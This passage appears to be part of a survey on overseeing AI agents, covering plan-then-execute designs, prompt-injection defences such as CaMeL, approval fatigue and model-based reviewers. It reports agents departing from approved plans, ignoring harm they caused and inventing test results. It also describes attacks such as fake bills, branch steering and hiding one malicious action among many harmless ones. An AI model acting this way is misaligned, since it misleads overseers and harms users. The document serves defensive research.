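A team can sometimes avoid the second run by having the agent work in a staging layer. The reviewer can then inspect the files it produced and commit those same files. The agent doesn't choose again, so variation between runs no longer matters. Test recognition also matters much less, since the reviewer commits the careful work even if the agent did it only because it suspected a test. Volkswagen's regulators couldn't reuse a test's output this way, because a car produces new exhaust on every drive.

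This works for a task with a finished result, such as a repaired program or a reorganised folder. It doesn't work for an agent that will answer customers' questions for a year, unless somebody reviews every answer before it goes out. And if the result is itself a program, committing it fixes the program's text but not what the program will do. For example, if an agent stages a script that deletes old log files every night, the reviewer also needs a preview of what the script will do when it runs.

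If a second run is unavoidable, a program can compare it with the rehearsal and stop the agent when the two diverge. Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences between runs began within the first two tool calls, so checking only those calls would catch many of them but miss the rest. It would also stop the agent for harmless differences, such as looking up a contact before opening the calendar when the rehearsal used the opposite order.

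## Plan-then-execute designs for AI agents

If an agent chooses its actions anew on every run, a reviewer has no fixed set of actions to approve. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent writes its whole plan before carrying it out, so a person or program can check the plan in between. The usual alternative is a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The agent takes one step, reads the result, and then chooses the next, so nobody can review the later steps in advance.

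### Robot plans and the execution monitor

The plan-then-execute design is much older than language models. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planning program for a robot that moved boxes between rooms. A programmer specifies each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what it makes true or false), and STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

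Suppose that the robot and a box are in room A, and the goal is to get the box into room B. In simplified form, the plan could look like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to the box | Robot and box in the same room | Robot beside the box |
| 2. Push the box to the door | Robot beside the box | Box at the door |
| 3. Push the box through the door | Robot beside the box, box at the door, door open | Box in room B |

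In 1972 Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson added an execution monitor, which checked before each step that the rest of the plan would still work. The conditions for this can be worked out backwards from the goal:

needed before step i = preconditions of step i + (needed before step i+1 − effects of step i)

Before step 3, the robot must be beside the box, the box must be at the door, and the door must be open. Step 2 brings the box to the door, so before step 2 only the other two conditions need to hold. If somebody closes the door while the robot is walking to the box, step 2 could still run, but the monitor detects that the plan can no longer succeed and triggers replanning. The monitor also looks for the latest point in the plan whose conditions hold. If the box is already at the open door with the robot beside it, the robot skips step 2.

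A STRIPS plan previews the effects of actions if the programmer described those actions correctly. If there is a vase behind the door and no description covers vases, the plan won't show that the box will break it. The monitor wouldn't detect the problem either, because it checks whether the robot can still reach the goal, not whether anything else gets damaged.

### Four levels of detail

Most language-model agents have no such formal descriptions. They write their plans in prose or code, and how much a plan tells the reviewer depends on its level of detail. Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy her mailbox by removing old newsletters:

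| Level | The plan | What Ana can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in prose | "Find old newsletters and clear them out" | Hardly anything, since "clear out" could mean archive or delete |
| Named tools | `search_mail`, then `delete_mail` | Sending or forwarding mail |
| Exact calls | `search_mail("unsubscribe", before="2026-01-01")`, then `delete_mail(results, permanent=True)` | Deleting mail from 2026, or mail without the word "unsubscribe" |
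| Effects | Permanent deletion of 3,412 listed messages | Deleting anything that isn't on the list |

Under any of the first three plans, the agent could delete Ana's plane tickets, because airlines also put an "unsubscribe" link at the bottom of their emails. The exact calls show her that the deletion is permanent, but only the list of effects shows which messages the agent will delete. To produce that list, somebody has to run the search before asking for approval. This is easy here because searching changes nothing, but it's harder if step 5 depends on something that step 4 changes. None of the four plans prevents any action unless a program stops the agent from departing from the plan.

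Most agents' plans list steps rather than preview their effects. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical format with seven sections: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the criteria for checking the result, and the risks. The lists of files come closest to previewing effects, but they don't show what the edited program will do.

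The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) sets a higher standard, recommending approval only for plans that identify every file or system that will change, the external side effects, and a way to undo the work. Such a plan would describe effects, but the agent would still be predicting them from its own understanding of the task. If that understanding doesn't include the fact that airlines use the word "unsubscribe", the tickets will be missing from the list of side effects too.

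### Why a fixed plan resists injected instructions

A list of steps can still improve security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. A ReAct agent chooses its next step after reading that text, so the hidden instructions can influence that choice. If a program fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text, the text can't add a call.

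*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists plan-then-execute as one of six designs that restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an e-mail to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant delete files or e-mail a stranger, but it can still change the text of the e-mail to the boss.

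The protection depends on how detailed the plan is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan fixes only the commands it will use, `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An injection could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Fixing the exact arguments in the plan would block this attack, but it would also block many legitimate requests. For example, an assistant asked to notify a user's regular collaborators about a holiday can't include their addresses in the plan, because it has to look through the user's mail to find them.

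A program has to guarantee that the agent keeps to its plan, because a model that has read an injection may stop following it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses a design in which a monitor between the model and its tools allows only the planned calls. The planner must also be safe from the attacker. *SPA* (2026) warns that a malicious tool description can bias the plan before the agent has used any tool.

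### CaMeL and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, turns the plan into a program and tries to protect the arguments as well. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains its three main parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted text.
2. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It can't call any tools.
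3. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.

Suppose Ana asks such an agent to pay the electricity bill that arrived by e-mail. The plan could look like this:

```
mail    = search_mail("electricity bill")
amount  = reader("How much is due?", mail)
account = reader("Which account should receive it?", mail)
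pay(account, amount)
```

An attacker who sends Ana a fake bill can't add a line to this program, but the reading model may return the attacker's account number. *SPA* describes this kind of attack, in which the agent follows exactly the intended steps and the money goes to the wrong place. CaMeL can defend against it because its labels record that the account number came from an e-mail. The interpreter can then refuse the payment if a policy requires payees to come from Ana's own list. Somebody has to write that policy, and if it is too strict, Ana won't be able to pay a new supplier.

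Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that, on a wider collection of tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but retained only 31.0% of the useful work.

Agent-Sentry is a competing defence, so its designers had less reason than CaMeL's own to get the best out of CaMeL. Part of the gap may also come from how well the tools' outputs were documented. A ReAct agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle the output before it exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the planner was reasonably useful only when it had a description of every tool's output format. The researchers consider writing these descriptions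 a modest, one-time job.

Better documentation wouldn't help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. In *Agent-Sentry*'s test, three agents that handled GitHub projects, everyday errands and shopping could do none of their useful work under CaMeL, because its planner couldn't lay out the whole task beforehand. If Ana asks an agent to do whatever her landlord's e-mail requests, the steps are in the untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a programming language for building such agents, also found that some kinds of task require weaker defences. The language requires the programmer to mark each such exception explicitly. The paper also reports gaps in CaMeL's protection.

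### A plan with forty branches

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed plans to agents that click and type, which seem especially unsuited to them because they normally look at the screen before every action. The planner writes a branch for each situation it can foresee. For example, the plan might include a step to check for a cookie banner (a notice asking for permission to track the visitor) and close it if there is one. A separate vision model makes these checks while the plan runs, but it can't change the plan.

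The plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. A person approving such a plan would have to consider every branch, which makes good judgement harder. A program could do some of the checking. CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Such a rule could require a backup before any deletion, whichever branch the agent takes.

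Without protection, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks. With a plan fixed in advance, it completed 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The abstract reports the higher figure, but achieving it in practice would require somebody to pick out the successful attempt. On a real computer, the failed attempts would have had real effects. The models date from 2025, and stronger planners would probably do better, since the choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of clicking model.

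Foerster and colleagues also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. An attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent carries out that approved step on the wrong target, clicking the advertisement and landing on the attacker's website. The group tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, and found attacks that got past each.

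*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that holds the agent to its committed plan and to constraints on the outcome. This works only if the plan and constraints correctly express what the user authorised, so it still depends on whoever writes and approves them.

### Plan modes in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor offer a plan mode, in which the agent explores a project and proposes a plan before it edits anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a similar mode for Microsoft Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions, presents its plan, and leaves plan mode once the user agrees. Its designers expect it to follow the plan after that.

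Plan mode satisfies the harmless condition only if something stops the agent from making changes while it plans. Claude Code relies on permissions for this. Anthropic's documentation lists plan mode as one of several permission modes, and according to the handbook, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. But users can also start Claude Code with an option to bypass permissions. If that option is available in an interactive terminal session, the agent's commands can run without a permission prompt or automatic screening, even in plan mode. The session can also automatically approve writes to protected paths, which most other modes never do. Someone who switches from bypass mode to plan mode as a precaution may therefore have much less protection than the name suggests.

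Another gap concerns tools that don't edit files. According to the handbook, Claude Code's documented prompts for browser use during planning cover recording an animation and opening a new tab, but not clicking or typing. An agent that clicks "Submit order" while researching a plan spends money without editing any source code.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a stricter method, in which a separate planning agent receives only tools that read and search, so it has no editing tool to misuse. The developers had previously switched a single agent between modes, but it sometimes failed to leave plan mode and stayed read-only until somebody intervened. That failure is inconvenient but safer than allowing edits during planning.

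Waypoint, a planning add-on for coding agents, instead relies on instructions. It tells the agent to write no project file except the plan (Felder, Cena and Chen, *Waypoint*, 2026). The agent may still run checks, which makes "read-only" hard to define. A project's tests may write files or empty a test database, and even a command with a dry-run flag can delete something, as GNU make showed. The model may also fail to follow the instructions, so enforcement depends on the permissions of the agent that Waypoint runs on.

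These restrictions end when the user accepts the plan. The agent can then edit files, and in an ordinary plan mode the accepted plan is only text in the model's context. The permission system doesn't check edits against the plan, so it treats an edit that departs from the plan like any other.

### How closely agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three fairly small models to write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether the agent had completed every step in the stated order. It ignored steps it couldn't check and allowed extra actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models:

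| Kind of task | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Software repairs | 12–25% |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 22–27% |
| Recorded website tasks | 28–45% |
| Tasks on working copies of websites | 42–68% |

On the recorded website tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten. These figures are rough, because it isn't always clear whether an action completes a step. The program's agreement with two human raters was 0.31 and 0.34, and the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

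An agent can depart from a plan for good reasons. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The plan, set by the developers' instructions rather than by the agent, was to find the fault, write a test that reproduced it, repair the code, and check the repair. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Other departures looked more like habit. When the researchers moved the reproduction test to after the repair, the model Devstral-small often still wrote it first.

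Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, which suggests that the agents had partly lost track of it as their records grew. But following a plan more closely doesn't always help. Agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, and they solved some problems only when the researchers removed the instruction to write a reproduction test.

Felder and colleagues examined whether agents follow the requirements that reviewers add to plans. Sixteen developers each approved one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and agents then carried out all 32 without supervision. The agents followed 11 of the 18 requirements that developers had added to the ordinary plans and 31 of the 33 added in Waypoint. Most of the requirements they missed concerned tests or final checks. In one case, a developer wanted to avoid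 changing 83 places in the code individually, so the plan included a shared module. The agent created the module, used it in one place, and made separate changes across 34 files.

Waypoint attaches a test or other criterion to each part of the plan and prompts the agent to record evidence that it met each one. This probably helped, but the developers made different requests in the two systems, so the comparison isn't exact. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the difference, because all 32 programs passed every test of the requested feature, including one in which the agent had stopped before starting the planned web and mobile work. Carrying out a Waypoint plan took longer (22 minutes instead of 15) and cost more ($4.15 instead of $3.29).

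These studies mostly measured omissions, and a skipped test is rarely dangerous by itself. To guard against harm, a reviewer needs to know how often agents take damaging actions that weren't in the plan. Oota and colleagues' program allowed extra actions, so an agent could have completed every planned step, deleted an unrelated folder, and still have counted as faithful.

### When the plan has to change

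A program can make an agent follow its plan, but a fixed plan can't respond to surprises, such as the changes of state between steps covered in an earlier section. If the agent revises the plan, it is no longer following the one the reviewer approved. For example, if Ana's mail server refuses to delete more than 500 messages at once, the agent has to stop or do something she didn't approve.

It is unclear how much a fixed plan reduces an agent's success in practice. Oota and colleagues also compared programs that enforced a fixed plan with programs that revised the remaining steps after each result. Across three models and four kinds of task, revision gave the higher success rate in seven of the 12 comparisons and the fixed plan in five. Revision helped all three models with household tasks, where an object may not be where the agent expected. On software repairs, two of the three models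 did better with the fixed plan.

A design can let the agent improvise within limits derived from the user's request. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the request and the list of tools, and lists the actions the task should need. The agent then works normally, and a program compares each action with that list before it runs. Exact matches pass, while other actions go through further checks, because a model may express the same call in different ways. This handles small variations better than unforeseen actions, which look much the same whether an obstacle or an attacker prompted them.

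Another is to ask for approval again, but only when the change matters. Felder and colleagues suggest renewed approval whenever the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. With a list of effects, the rule can be more precise:

continue without asking if new effects ⊆ approved effects

The symbol ⊆ means that every new effect is already among the approved ones. If Ana has approved the deletion of 3,412 listed messages, the agent may switch to deleting them in seven batches without asking, because the effects are the same. It has to ask before emptying the whole folder instead. Asking less often matters because people tire of repeated requests, and He, Demartini and Gadiraju found in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) that a plausible plan can mislead users even when it's wrong (the next section covers such studies).

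However, the rule has a serious gap. Suppose a team approves a plan to copy a database table to a new server and then delete the original. The copying fails, and the agent revises its plan to skip that step. The only remaining effect is the deletion, which the team approved, so the rule allows it and the team loses its data. The approval must therefore include conditions as well as effects, such as "delete the original only if the new table contains every row". This is a STRIPS precondition, and a program can check it just before the deletion, as the 1972 monitor did for the robot.

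The rule also needs a reliable list of effects. If the agent writes the list for its revised plan, it can leave out the same effects as before. A dry run or a staging layer gives better evidence where one is available. The agent can then revise its plan freely until it commits the changes.

For actions that can't be staged, such as sending an e-mail, approval can wait until the agent has worked out the exact request. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Suppose an agent is about to e-mail an invoice to a manager. A trusted program outside the agent records the complete request, including the recipient, the invoice version and the user's identity. A set of rules, or the user in risky cases, approves only that request. Only a separate program can send the e-mail, and it first checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and hasn't already been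 used. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the e-mail isn't sent.

On AgentDojo, SecureClaw cut the share of successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The agent can change its plan freely because approval applies to each consequential action, not to the plan. But rules applied to one action at a time can miss harm caused by several actions together, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that the user wanted every action their rules allow. If the rules permit sending invoices to any manager, the agent can still choose the wrong manager.

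## What reviewers see and whether they catch errors

SecureClaw refers risky requests to the user, which helps only if the user notices errors, such as an invoice about to go to the wrong manager. Whether the user notices depends partly on what the screen shows and partly on how many requests they have already read that day.

### Commands, summaries and effects

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, give an example of a harmless request that is hard to read. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`. Codex asked for permission to run a one-line script, abridged here:

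```
set -e; if [ ! -f ../foo ]; then ... fi; sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo; rg -n ...
```

The script checks that the file exists, makes the replacement, and searches the file to confirm it. Only the `sed` part changes anything. In the notation that programmers use for differences between files, the effect of the whole script is:

```
-hello
+replaced
 world
```

Almost anyone can judge the diff, but judging the command takes some knowledge of the shell and the file's contents. If the file had mentioned *Othello*, the same command would have turned the title into "Otreplaced", and only the diff would have shown the mistake. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so a user could have approved a class of future edits after seeing one.

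Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains, even though the command looks routine. Of the 290 public reports of misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved an approval prompt that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent approve everything automatically. People post such reports when something has gone wrong or looks unsafe, so the counts don't measure how common either problem is.

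An agent's summary is easier to read than a command, but it is weaker evidence than a diff computed by the system. If a misunderstanding led the agent to take a harmful action, the agent's description of that action is likely to repeat the misunderstanding, as with its forecasts. In 68% of the cases where the reports showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. An agent that has read an injected instruction may also describe its work the way the attacker wants.

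A file system computes a diff from the files themselves, so the agent's beliefs about what it changed don't affect it. The diff leaves out actions outside the files, such as sending an e-mail, and doesn't explain why anything changed. The agent's summary is still useful alongside it because it states what the agent meant to do. If the summary mentions only a renamed variable but the diff shows a deleted folder, the reviewer knows to check the deletion.

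### Trust in plausible plans

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are out of date, but the participants' reactions to its mistakes are less likely to be.

The agent wrote a plan for each task, and three of the six plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent at each step as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

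Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the correct plans, and about the same share trusted the faulty ones. Some of the faults were mild, and the agent often paid the credit card bill correctly despite an imperfect plan. But the plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, and the agent then skipped one of them. At most a fifth of these participants distrusted that plan.

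Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct, and when the agent then worked alone, its success rate at setting alarms fell from 95% to 75%. In the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Correcting the agent as it worked helped more in the Japan trip task, where people could replace an itinerary that didn't match the request, and success rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control got 56% right and people with neither got 54%, but those with more control found the work more demanding.

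Current agents make far fewer of these mistakes. But their wrong plans are probably at least as plausible as GPT-3.5's, so there is little reason to expect people to spot them more easily.

### A faster display that raised confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve the display. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. It shows the user a list of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. Participants mostly reviewed finished work, but the task is similar to reviewing a preview because they had to decide whether to accept a result based on a description of how the agent had reached it.

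In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it although the browser showed only two.

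The second study compared three new displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that easy to conclude, but an agent can open the right page and still copy the wrong price.

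The final study combined the specification with the full record of steps and compared it with the original display. Each display received 48 judgements, half of them on wrong answers. The counts below follow from the published averages:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
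| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the old one. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, because they accepted two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, by 0.85. All of these estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

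The green ticks in the display probably contributed to the misplaced confidence. They appeared beside every requirement that the agent's own record described as met, even if the agent had not met it. The list of assumptions seems more promising because it shows choices the agent made without asking, such as whether the family qualified for a local resident's discount.

### Faults that pass the tests

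Programmers can run the code they review, so they should have an advantage. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks didn't cover. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

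Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In one task the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far the participants got:

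| Step | Silent-fault tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults by more general checking or by reading the code. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. The largest share of missed faults came from people who reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In five cases, the fault was visible in the output but the programmer misread the output.

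Confidence was again a poor indicator of whether participants had caught the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the faults they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

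A visible failure may briefly sharpen attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The faults were also planted and varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% isn't a general rate for code review. But participants had just one short function to check and could run it as often as they liked, which most approval prompts don't allow.

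### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) describes this problem among users of the coding agent Cursor and says it gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts.

Vendors' figures show that users rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%, but reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 43% of active command-line users have a rule that lets programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, run without a prompt. According to The Decoder's *AI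 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The 39% figure isn't evidence of vigilance, since people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better. Measuring vigilance requires planting dangerous requests and counting the refusals.

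An outside company ran a test for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

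Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models attention as a limited budget. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that,

chance of catching request n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − 25)

until the chance reaches 20%, where it stays. At the 45th request it is 60%, and from the 65th onward it is 20%. Turan combined this reviewer with a program that scores 125 agent actions for risk and asks about those above a threshold. If the program asked about everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. If it asked about only the riskiest 64%, then 42% did. Asking more often made the system less safe, because harmless requests used up the attention that dangerous ones needed.

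An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough for a 40% success rate against a program that asked about most routine actions. A program that asked about a quarter of them resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed fatigue, and nobody fitted the curve to real people. The comparison with Anthropic's testers suggests that the model overestimates reviewers. Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts could have kept their catch rate from falling to 5%, but might not have raised it much above 17%. It is also hard to decide which requests deserve attention. When Turan had a language model label the actions in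 the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### When most alarms are false

Fatigue is worse if the previews themselves are noisy. Suppose a team reviews 200 infrastructure plans in a year. Sixty of them show spurious changes, for the reasons given in the section on plans, and one other plan shows a real deletion of a database that the company needs. The share of alarming plans that matter is

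1 ÷ (60 + 1) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. A reviewer who waves every alarming plan through is right 60 times out of 61.

At five minutes each, checking the 61 alarming plans properly takes about five hours and finds one deletion. If the team removes the causes of most spurious changes, so that only five plans a year show them, one alarming plan in six is real and checking all six takes half an hour. Alarms are then worth reading, even with the same display and equally skilled reviewers. This is a reason to fix the cause of a spurious change even when the change is harmless, although the work is easy to postpone because nothing is broken.

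### Fewer reviews and better aim

One remedy is to stage changes so that a few larger approvals replace many small ones. A person who spends ten minutes a day on 120 prompts has five seconds for each. If they spent those ten minutes on one finished, staged change, they would have close to the average time the programmers needed to find and fix one silent fault.

A sandbox removes more approval prompts. In an illustrative sample that OpenAI published from its internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* first allows actions on an approved list, then runs what it can in a sandbox, and passes the rest to a language model, which can refer an action to the user.

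In a larger review, a reviewer may accept one doubtful change because refusing it would mean throwing away two hours of good work, so the tool should allow partial refusals. Larger reviews also take more reading. Participants in all three Magentic-UI studies complained about the amount of material, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that summarising the steps could hide the errors.

Highlighting destructive changes makes them faster to find and leaves reviewers fewer false alarms to check. In Ana's list of 4,000 rsync changes, putting the four deletions at the top would make them hard to miss. If only three of the team's 60 spurious plans show a false deletion, a reviewer who reads the deletions first has four plans to check, including the one with a real deletion.

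Of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. An agent that overwrites a document with a placeholder destroys its contents as thoroughly as if it had deleted the file. A display should therefore mark overwritten contents as well as deletions, along with any file that an action reads and could send elsewhere.

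Automatic rules can apply the same distinctions without anyone reading the list. Many agents already filter commands, but a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting the file with Python. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the command's text instead of its effect. A rule on effects, such as "stop if more than ten files outside the project would disappear", works whichever command the agent uses and however many requests it has already checked.

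A rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and it works only if the preview is accurate. But it could check whether the files Ana is about to delete exist in any other backup, and prompt her only if they don't. She could answer that prompt much more easily than she could judge whether 4,000 changes look right.

### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, a second language model makes most approval decisions. According to Anthropic, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer with its explanations, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the reviewer directly. When Anthropic tried including the omitted material, the reviewer caught fewer of the actions that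 went beyond the agent's instructions.

The check has two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model reconsiders the action with more reasoning. In Anthropic's first tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a judgement that is also difficult for people. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

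On the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, auto mode did far better than they did:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. If the testers had reviewed everything it allowed, and behaved as they did in the study, the total would have risen to 943, or 89.6%. A tired reviewer adds very little to a good automatic check, at least when the danger is visible in the command's text. Someone working on their own project would have information the model lacks, such as which folder holds the only copy of their thesis.

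Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

Model reviewers also benefit from seeing more than the command. After the testing company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's reviewer, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer now also sees which files have uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work.

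Like a separate predictor, a second model used as a reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. The same actions still need review; only the reviewer changes. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature in Codex, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and denied seven, three of which led to a question to the user. Users were rarely interrupted, but the figures don't show how many of the 713 approved requests were safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

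### Whether people should review at all

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that people are bad at oversight and that automation makes them worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when the machine fails. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, although agents often depart from their plans, as the previous section showed.

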